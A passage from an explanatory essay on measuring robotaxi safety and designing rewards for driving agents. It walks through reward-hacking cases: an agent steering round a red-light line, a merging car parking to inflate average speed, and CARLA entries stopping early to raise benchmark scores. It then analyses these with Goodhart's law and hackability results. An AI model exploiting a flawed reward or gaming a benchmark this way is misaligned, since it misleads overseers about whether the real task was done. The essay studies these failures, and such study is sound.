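Crashes are closer to what people care about than fines or violations, but the count depends on which crashes are reported. Robotaxi companies must report even trivial contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such bumps, and federal estimates suggest that about a third of their injury crashes aren't reported to the police either. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

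Waymo's own comparison focuses on more serious crashes. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (3, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers). The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and adjusts for how much Waymo drives in the more dangerous parts of each city.

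The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison can't show whether Waymo's freeway driving is safe. It also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has since made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the study covered 50 million Waymo miles, and Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco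 may come from inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable. In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, 90%. The two results are compatible because they count different kinds of crashes, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on which kind is counted.

Both comparisons still show that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on city streets. The error in the human figures would have to be very large to reverse that result.

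Deaths leave less doubt about severity, but there are too few of them to give a reliable rate. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported two deaths in crashes involving automated vehicles between the start of federal reporting in 2021 and June 2026. If deaths occur at random, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 deaths over the same distance, a thirtyfold range. A company can't use a measure this uncertain to choose between two versions of its software.

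None of these rates is a full objective. Knox and colleagues think a driving reward should measure eight things, and they point out that each rate covers only distance and one kind of bad event.

### Violations without harm, and harm without violations

*Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. Over much the same period, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers would have had, so the fines are a poor measure of the fleet's safety. Some of the ticketed stops may have been harmless, while others may have forced a cyclist into traffic, and the average fine of $115 doesn't distinguish between them.

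Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane and school-bus violations behind its recalls, but a car that passes a stopped school bus creates a risk even if no child is crossing. Since serious crashes are rare, regulators who waited for the crash rate to rise would learn about such a fault only after it had hurt people. Violations can give an earlier warning if someone checks which rules the cars are breaking and where.

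Legal driving can also do harm. Robotaxis from Cruise, which General Motors later closed, braked hard without good reason, and drivers behind ran into them. The police usually blame the driver behind in such crashes, so a count of Cruise's violations could have missed the problem. Federal regulators investigated in 2023 and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Rear-end crashes made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, however, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars.

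A worse case came in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off and dragged the person 20 feet. In its recall, Cruise explained that the software had tried to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is normally the right thing to do after a collision, but here it made the injuries worse.

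Cars can cause harm without crashing. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets because the traffic lights had gone out. A stuck car can delay an ambulance, so California now asks companies whether a stranded car was blocking emergency vehicles.

### Putting a price on everything

Knox and colleagues suggest replacing the law's penalties with the cost of a drive's outcomes. This financial reward would measure, in dollars, the change in expected profit across everyone the drive affects. All the terms would have the same unit, so the designer would no longer have to invent weights. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used such a reward for driving, but they found some of the prices easier to obtain than they had expected. For example, the US transport department publishes values for life and travel time.

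The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If 10 million people would each pay $1.42 to avoid a one-in-10-million risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

In the example of the illegal turn, a financial reward sensibly favours obeying the sign, because the turn saves $0.30 but does $1.42 of expected harm. The fine is left out of the calculation because it only moves money from the company to the state. Converting rewards to money is also a good way to check existing ones. If a kilometre of progress is worth a dollar, the running example's 50-point crash penalty is equivalent to $50, which is less than the price of a new bumper.

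But adding up everyone's gains and losses can justify actions that most people would reject. If the car carries five passengers, the minute it saves is worth $1.50 in total, which is more than the $1.42 of harm, so the agent should now make the turn. Traffic law makes no such exception for full cars, and the pedestrian who bears the risk gets none of the benefit. The designer could add a price for breaking a rule that others rely on, but no government publishes such a price.

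Governments also change the monetary values they publish. The US consumer safety agency began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's in 2024, then withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. An agent using the doubled value would accept half as much risk to a child as to an adult to save the same minute.

Other outcomes are hard to price. Passengers may be frightened when a car brakes late, even if it was never going to hit anything. Knox and colleagues doubt that surveys would measure this well and suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again. Progress towards a destination is also hard to price. A fixed price per kilometre gives the same average reward to a service that always drops people off halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the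 second for their own commutes.

The biggest practical difficulty is estimating the probability of harm. If the illegal turn carried a one-in-50-million risk of death instead of one in 10 million, the expected harm would be 28 cents, and the turn would be worth making. Nobody can measure the risk of a single manoeuvre that precisely from crash records, because 271 million miles of driving have produced only three serious crashes. A designer would have to estimate it from simulations, near misses or violations, so the reward would still depend on proxies even though every term was in dollars.

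## How do driving agents exploit the rules they are trained on?

An agent trained on a proxy sometimes finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that both terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed formula. In a common example, an agent rewarded for progress drives in circles, collecting the same reward on every lap and never reaching its goal.

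Bad driving alone doesn't prove that a reward function has a loophole, because the agent may have learned poorly. To check for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same drive changed just enough to remove it. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

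### Driving round a red light

Sisask et al., at the University of Tartu, want to put a self-play agent in a real car in their Estonian city. For their August 2026 study they trained it on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, in short episodes where 32 simulated drivers shared an area 200 metres square. Traffic lights changed at random, and a red light lasted between half a second and ten seconds. The drivers had different reward weights in training, but for testing the team set every weight to its maximum, which gives these rewards:

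| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint, about every 5 seconds | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | −1, and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Crossing a stop line while its light is red | −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² | −0.1 per second |
| Facing the wrong way along a lane | up to −0.25 per second |
| Driving one metre from the lane centre | about −0.02 per second |
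| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.0025 per second |
| Ignoring a stop sign, or not letting a pedestrian cross | no term |

The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line on the road. An agent loses a point if the outline of its car touches the line while the line is red. But the line covers only the lane that leads into the junction, so an agent can steer into the oncoming lane, drive around the line, and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

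The agent learned to do this. Sisask et al. tested it in the CARLA simulator, which detects red-light violations by its own method, and inspected 110 of the violations by hand. They classified about 16% (roughly 18) as this kind of reward hacking.

The table allows a rough version of Knox and colleagues' check. A moving car earns about 0.25 points every five seconds, so waiting loses about 0.05 points per second. Crossing the red line loses as much as 20 seconds of waiting, and no red light in training lasted that long, so an agent should wait rather than cross. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the lane it is actually in, a one-second detour through the oncoming lane loses only 0.25 points, so the detour has the higher return whenever the light will stay red for more than five seconds. This estimate leaves out discounting and the risk of meeting an oncoming car.

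On these figures, the penalty for crossing the line is large enough. The loophole comes from where the line ends, so raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would not make the detour less attractive.

Sisask et al. suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would penalize the detour, but it would need an exception for a car that entered on green and is still in the junction when the light turns red. They do not explain why the agent that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on a very similar reward ran hardly any red lights.

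### Two definitions of running a red light

The other 84% of the violations were much less alarming, because the car had already crossed the stop line when the light went from green to yellow to red. The training simulator didn't count this as a violation, since the light wasn't red when the car touched the line. CARLA, as Sisask et al. describe it, counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has crossed the line. They think this mismatch caused the violations.

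Other researchers use yet another definition. In *CaRL*, a car runs a red light if it enters the junction while its light is red. Taken literally, the three definitions treat the same cars differently:

| What the car does | Tartu training | CARLA | *CaRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cleared the line but not reached the junction when the light turns red, then drives on | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
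| Is halfway into the junction when the light turns red | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
| Goes round the line on red | Allowed | Violation | Violation |

Nearly everyone would say that the car that went round the line had run a red light, but few drivers would say that about a car halfway into the junction. None of the definitions is careless, but each has to turn "don't run a red light" into a test of where the car is at one moment, and the car takes a second or two to travel from the line into the junction.

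The mismatch also makes the violation count misleading. The total of 110 is about six times the number of times the agent dodged a red light, while the training simulator's count does not show that it dodged any.

### Stop signs, side roads and crosswalks

The agent also drove past many stop signs in CARLA because its reward has no penalty for crossing the lines that mark them. The Tartu map records stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, so a penalty would apply to both. Yield signs are much more common there, and the team did not want its car to stop at them when nobody was coming.

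Sisask et al. watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction that the agent needed to deal with. In another 24%, the agent did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a situation that would have been dangerous at a yield sign too. Most of the violations were therefore what the designers had asked for, a car that treats a stop sign as a yield sign.

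The team built 63 scenarios to test whether the agent had learned which car should yield. In each, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if both had kept their speed. No cars collided. The car on the side road yielded, as it should, in 41% of the scenarios, and the car on the main road yielded in the other 59%.

The team hid the stop lines from the agent and ran the 63 scenarios again. The behaviour changed in only one, where the side-road car now gave way although it hadn't before. The test therefore gives no evidence that the agent uses the lines at all. Its correct decisions probably had some other cause, so the 41% result doesn't show that it had partly learned the rule.

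Self-play helps explain how the cars avoided each other anyway. The same policy drove both cars, so any shared habit for deciding who goes first would prevent a crash, whether or not it matched the law. A human driver on the main road doesn't share that habit and expects the side-road car to wait, but in more than half of these scenarios that car would have gone first.

At crosswalks, the agent stopped for a pedestrian who was waiting to cross in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenarios, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and cut in front in 15%. Sisask et al. count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%, compared with 14% if only stopping counts.

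The agent did learn some rules without a specific reward for them. In all but one of the 128 scenarios where it started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes before turning, although before left turns it often waited until the last few seconds. Turning from the wrong lane can put a car in the path of the car beside it, so the collision penalty probably already discourages this. But taking another car's right of way doesn't lead to a collision as long as the other car brakes.

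One remedy is to penalize the agent for failing to yield, but Sisask et al. have not found a general algorithm for determining whether a car yielded. The car's speed at the line isn't enough to tell. A driver who sees another car early may yield properly by slowing slightly to let it pass, then cross without stopping, and a driver with a long gap can cross at full speed because there is nobody to yield to. Yielding depends on whether the other driver had to adjust, so the simulator must work out what that driver would have done otherwise. A simpler test could open a new loophole. If the agent lost points only when the other car braked hard, for example, it could still pull out in ways that made the other car brake gently.

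### Parking the car that should merge

Unlike the Tartu team, whose loophole was unintended, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built flawed rewards on purpose in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to see which ones agents would exploit. In one of their simulations, an agent controls a car joining a highway from a slip road, and a standard model of human driving controls the cars already on the highway. The agent sees the positions and speeds of nearby cars and chooses its own car's acceleration.

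The true objective combined short average journey times with gentle acceleration. The flawed reward replaced journey time with average speed, which normally rises as journeys get shorter. Agents with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed its traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. This raised the average speed because the highway cars no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

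Suppose there are ten cars, each with 500 metres to travel, and we count a car that never arrives as taking ten minutes. These speeds are invented:

| | Car merges | Car parks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 25 m/s | 29 m/s |
| Speed of the tenth car | 25 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 26.1 m/s |
| Average journey time | 20 s | 76 s |

When the tenth car parks, its speed falls by 25 m/s, but the other nine cars each gain enough speed to raise the average. The average journey time also rises, because the parked car takes ten minutes longer while the other nine each save less than three seconds.

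Above a certain network size, the proxy reward suddenly rose and the true reward suddenly fell, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Giving the agent finer control over its acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

They tested nine flawed rewards: four for traffic, two for a simulated government's response to COVID, two for the Atari game Riverraid, and one for insulin doses. They sorted the flaws into three types.

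| Type of flaw | What is wrong | Example from traffic | True reward fell in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right quantities have the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same idea | Average speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The measurement covers too small an area or period | Measuring speed only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

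In this classification, the red line in Tartu is a flaw of scope, because it detects crossings in one lane only.

Larger networks therefore lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. Four of the five, including three of the traffic cases, involved a phase transition. In the other four cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. In traffic, for example, setting the penalty for acceleration too low made little difference. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving without shooting also raised the game score, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

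These counts refer only to network size. One of the Riverraid rewards counted as harmless did lower the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer. The table's nine examples are also too few to show that misweighting is generally safer than the other flaws. An earlier driving example, in which the crash penalty was too small to outweigh a few minutes of progress, is a case of misweighting.

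Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, they had labelled seven of 23 policies as problematic. Two of their detectors gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A third did so 71% of the time. None of the three worked well on every task.

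This experiment shows that a reward can look fine with a small network and fail with a larger one. It doesn't show how often designers make such mistakes, because Pan and colleagues planted the flaws themselves. The merging agent was also unusual because it earned reward for the speed of all the traffic. Most driving agents earn reward for their own progress and would gain nothing by parking.

### Stopping early to win a benchmark

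In Tartu and in the merging simulation, the training algorithm found the loophole. On the leaderboard of the CARLA simulator, engineers found one themselves. The leaderboard ranks agents by their driving score:

> driving score = percentage of the route completed × penalty factor

According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed number: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that hits two vehicles and runs a red light has a factor of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25.

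This works on short routes. But the 20 official validation routes average 12.39 kilometres, with around 100 staged hazards each. Suppose an agent hits one vehicle per kilometre and commits no other infractions. Its score after d kilometres is

> score = 100 × (d ÷ 12.39) × 0.6ᵈ

If the agent finishes the route, it scores about 0.18 out of 100. If it stops after two kilometres, it scores about 5.8, or 32 times as much. Driving the second kilometre doubles the distance and multiplies the penalty factor by 0.6, so the score rises by 20%. Driving the third increases the distance by only half and multiplies the penalty factor by 0.6 again, so the score falls by 10%. Each later kilometre lowers the score further.

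Stopping has no penalty of its own. If an agent does nothing for 180 seconds, the simulator ends the route and moves on to the next one.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when an agent can raise its score by stopping early. If vehicle collisions are the only infractions, their formula implies that stopping helps an agent that would otherwise have more than about two collisions per route. Other infractions lower that threshold, and one crash can lead to several penalties. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, found that many timeouts on these routes result directly from a collision. A timeout multiplies the score by another 0.7.

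Zimmerlin and colleagues measured the effect of stopping early on their own agent, which had learned by imitation. Driving normally on the validation routes, it completed 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96. When they made it stop after about a kilometre, it completed only 11.5% but scored 5.10. They write that the higher score "does not reflect any actual improvement in driving behavior". Stopping early also raised the score of a version that had not trained in the test town, from 1.08 to 3.73.

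The winner of the main, sensor-based track of the 2024 CARLA challenge did this too, and said so. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe an agent that tracks how far it has driven and stops after a set distance. It waits until the steering is nearly straight, so that it does not come to rest in the middle of a junction where other cars might hit it. They tried four distances on the official test server:

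| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

The runner-up, Zimmerlin and colleagues' agent, scored 5.18, so CarLLaVA would have lost its lead with either of the two shorter distances. Scores also varied a lot by chance. In three repeat runs of each version, the 2,100-metre one scored between 5.3 and 6.8 and the 2,400-metre one between 4.8 and 6.3, so the difference between them is weak evidence that either distance is better.

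Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entry stopped early in some way, because none completed more than 18.1% of the distance. This is less certain, since an agent that gets stuck also covers little distance. But the CARLA team has confirmed that participants had worked out the strategy, and complained that their aim had become to find the best moment to stop.

Stopping can be the right decision, because a car that hits another vehicle every kilometre should not be on the road. But the leaderboard is supposed to compare how well agents drive. With early stopping, it compared them on only the first couple of kilometres of much longer routes, and the result depended partly on how well each team had guessed the best stopping distance.

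### Repairing the driving score

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. In version 2.1, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, infractions add up before they reduce the score:

> penalty factor = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of the penalties for all infractions)

Hitting a vehicle now adds 0.7 to the sum, and hitting a pedestrian adds 1. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, a normalised score that multiplies the percentage completed by the average penalty factor per kilometre. For the agent that hits one vehicle per kilometre, the three formulas give these scores:

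| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 km | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| 4 km | 4.2 | 8.5 | 19.4 |
| 8 km | 1.1 | 9.8 | 38.7 |
| 12.39 km | 0.18 | 10.3 | 60.0 |

Under both repairs, an agent that crashes at a steady rate always gains by driving on. But some agents can still gain by stopping early under version 2.1, although CARLA says that early stopping "will no longer be valid". An agent that has completed 70% of a route without an infraction and is certain to hit one vehicle in the rest scores 70 if it stops and 100 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 59 if it finishes. A team that knew its agent was bad at something that usually came late in a route could therefore gain by having it stop before that point. This would be harder to exploit than the old formula because the test routes are secret.

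The normalised score removes the incentive in this example too, since finishing would score 96. But it does so by making a crash matter very little. With the penalty factors from version 2.0, one collision in a 12-kilometre drive takes only four points out of 100 off the agent's score. The designer again has to choose between a penalty large enough to make stopping attractive and one too small to discourage crashing.

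*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalised score for the long validation routes because the ordinary driving score can fall as an agent gets further. Its planner, which receives exact information about its surroundings, scored 28.6 and completed 90.6% of the distance. The rule-based program it learned to copy scored 61.6, and Zimmerlin and colleagues' agent, without early stopping, scored 4.9. The scores distinguish how well the three drive over a whole route, but they can't be compared with the table above because they use harsher penalties. The factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.12 instead of 0.6, so one collision in a 12-kilometre drive would take about 16 points off an agent's score instead of four.

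### Why published rewards seem to have few loopholes

Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. The nearest example was the racing agent mentioned earlier, which kept to the middle of the track when it should have cut the bends. This is evidence that driving agents don't routinely find absurd ways to score points.

The lack of obvious loopholes in print may also reflect how designers develop their rewards. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the ten papers they studied most closely about their process, and eight described it. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward, and the published paper will contain only the version that worked. Published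 papers therefore give little evidence of how often loopholes turn up during design.

Trial and error is a sensible way to find mistakes that someone can see. Knox and colleagues accept it for tuning reward shaping, or when watching the agent teaches the designer something new about good driving. They object to changing the definition of good driving just because it is hard for an agent to learn. For example, if a designer lowers the crash penalty to get a parked car moving, later, better agents will train on the same low penalty.

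The method also depends on what the designer happens to look at. An agent that goes around the red line in Tartu commits no violations by its own simulator's count. Sisask et al. noticed the problem because they tested the agent in a second simulator that defines violations differently and watched the recordings. A rare or subtle loophole may never appear in the few drives that a designer watches between adjustments.

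Even a thorough inspection covers only the agent that the designer inspected. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning. They warn that a reward can overfit, working under the trial conditions but having unknown effects elsewhere. Pan and colleagues' merging car shows how this could happen. A designer who tried the average-speed reward on a small network would have seen the car merge normally and approved the reward, but a larger network trained on the same reward learns to park.

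Tuning the reward can also distort comparisons between training algorithms. If a team adjusts the reward until algorithm A drives well and then trains algorithm B on the same reward, A has an advantage unrelated to which is better. When Knox and colleagues wrote, they knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards this way.

Designers can supplement trial and error by checking the reward function directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of sets of drives matches a person's. This could expose a bad reward even if the current agent is too weak to exploit it. But the measure can mislead if the person's answers don't reflect what they believe, and someone still has to include the right drives in the comparison. A person would prefer a car that waits at a red light to one that goes round it in the oncoming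 lane, but a designer who has never seen an agent do this may not think to include it.

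## Is this Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law describes a measure that works until someone optimizes for it. Some failures of driving agents follow this pattern, but others come from rewards that scored bad driving higher than good driving even before training began.

In an invented example of this pattern, a van is parked partly in the lane and the agent has three options. The proxy measures progress, contact and time out of lane. The true value also depends on the chance that the van's door opens or somebody steps out from behind it.

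| Option | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pull out with room to spare | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent with coarse steering can't hold the narrow line past the van. It can only wait or pull out, so it learns to pull out, which is the best option. An agent with finer control learns to squeeze past, which scores 0.8 instead of 0.6 but has a true value of 0.4 instead of 0.9.

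### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. They give no driving examples, but there is a plausible one for each mechanism.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true value plus a random error, the option with the highest score probably has both a high true value and a positive error. For example, the NAVSIM planner DriveZero picks the one of 64 paths with the highest predicted score. Suppose all 64 were equally good and the predictions had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two points. The chosen path's predicted score would then be nearly five points too high on average.

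This can be harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the high ones. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* notes that if the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, picking the option with the highest score is still the best strategy.

Noise causes more bad choices when some options have much larger errors than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates are typically off by $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad ones about nine times in ten. For the same reason, a planner whose scorer is unreliable on unusual paths will tend to choose them.

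The outcome also depends on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs, and that long tails, meaning a substantial chance of huge errors, make the strong form more likely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* adds that the result can be bad even if the errors are independent of the true value.

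Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to situations unlike those where the proxy worked. The car that parked on a slip road to raise the average speed of traffic is a good example. When every car keeps moving, higher average speed means shorter journeys, but this stops being true once one car never arrives. Squeezing past the van is similar, because the proxy ranks the two ordinary options correctly and fails only on the unusual one. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

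In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative. Suppose attentive drivers stay near the lane centre and notice cyclists early. Lane keeping would then correlate with safety in recordings of human driving, because attention causes both. But an agent rewarded for staying near the centre can learn to do so without getting better at noticing cyclists. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, training on a proxy that favours length can produce longer answers that are no better.

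Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The teams that made their agents stop early on the CARLA leaderboard fit this description, since the organisers wanted to compare how well the agents drove and the teams wanted to win. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to an incentive "cobra effects", after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

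It is less clear whether a driving agent can be the second party. The agent had no goal before the designer supplied the reward, so it has no separate goal to pursue by cheating. When an agent learns to drive round a red light, extremal Goodhart seems the better description, because drivers who run a light normally cross the stop line and the agent has learned an unusual path that avoids it.

Some failures fit none of the four kinds of Goodhart's law, because the reward never tracked good driving in the first place. In the audit of published rewards, seven of nine gave a car that crashed halfway through its route a higher return than a parked one. Anyone could have worked this out from the formulas. Likewise, the agent in Tartu drove past stop signs because its reward had no term for them.

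### Can any proxy be safe from hacking?

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true objective but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that they rank in opposite orders:

> proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

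The van example is hackable, with squeezing past as A and pulling out as B. Suppose the designer notices and lowers the proxy for squeezing past from 0.8 to 0.6, the same as for pulling out. Now the proxy and the true reward don't rank any two of the three options in opposite orders.

But a policy can also choose at random. An agent that tosses a coin between waiting and pulling out gets an average proxy of 0.4 and an average true value of 0.6. Squeezing past has a proxy of 0.6 and a true value of 0.4, so the proxy still ranks the worse policy higher. To remove every conflict of this kind, the designer would have to set the proxy for squeezing past exactly one-sixth of the way from the proxy for waiting to the proxy for pulling out, or about 0.267, because its true value of 0.4 is one-sixth of the way from that of waiting (0.3) to that of pulling out (0.9).

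Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the agent can use any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is still true when considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely act at random. The exception is a finite list of policies, for which a simpler or different unhackable proxy always exists.

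In their example, a robot can clean any of a house's three rooms, which are equally worth cleaning. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Leaving things out is harmless here only if everything left out matters no more, in total, than any single thing included. A driving reward rarely meets this condition because progress comes in tiny amounts, so a reward without a comfort term will favour a harsh stop that saves a tenth of a second.

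The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Driving is continuous, but a simulator stores numbers with limited precision, and a designer can add recent motion to the state if the reward depends on it. Driving policies usually assign a probability to each action. The theorem therefore probably applies well enough to rule out a perfectly safe proxy for a driving network.

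However, knowing that a reward is hackable is little help in predicting how an agent will drive. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse. The definition even counts policies with a high true value and a low proxy value, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They concede that their definition may be too strict.

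### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain with geometry how training on one proxy can first help and then harm. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later moments. The return is then a simple sum:

> return = sum of (how often the policy takes an action in a state × the reward for doing so)

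Each policy becomes a point in space, and each reward function becomes a direction in which the return increases. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and its corners are policies that never act at random. Training moves the point through the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

For the van, the shape is a triangle with one corner for each option. Suppose the agent starts by choosing each option a third of the time and always moves in the steepest direction:

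| Stage of training | Wait | Pull out | Squeeze past | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Agent no longer waits | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At first the agent raises the proxy mainly by waiting less, which also raises the true value. Then it reaches the edge of the triangle, where it never waits. From there it can raise the proxy only by replacing pulling out with squeezing past, which lowers the true value.

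The true reward always rises at first if the angle between the two reward directions is below 90 degrees and the agent starts away from any edge. In this example the angle is about 70 degrees. A real driving problem has an enormous number of edges. Each time training reaches one, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This becomes more likely as training continues, because it turns further from the proxy's original direction. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two reward directions is smaller.

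Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that the effect doesn't need a contrived reward. That percentage isn't an estimate for driving, because people don't choose driving rewards at random and it includes drops of any size.

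They also derived a rule for when to stop training. (This is different from the leaderboard trick, where the car stops.) The designer first chooses θ, the largest angle that the proxy and the true reward might plausibly have between them. Training should then stop when

> gain in proxy return ÷ change in behaviour < sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

In the van example, the gain drops to about 33% of the steepest possible rate when the agent stops waiting. With θ at 70 degrees, the threshold is 94%, so training ends there. The final true value is 0.60, better than the 0.40 that full training produces but well below the 0.90 for always pulling out. If the designer had believed the angle was below 19 degrees, training would have continued to the end.

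The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. Because it is based on the worst case, it stops training even when more training would have helped.

For driving, the hardest requirement to meet is θ. If the designer's estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, which might work for comfort or courtesy. Crashes are harder, because an expert who watches a few hundred drives by a competent agent may not see any. The method also needs a measure of how much the agent's behaviour has changed, which designers can only approximate when the state includes the position and speed of every nearby car.

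### Proxies that work for ordinary driving

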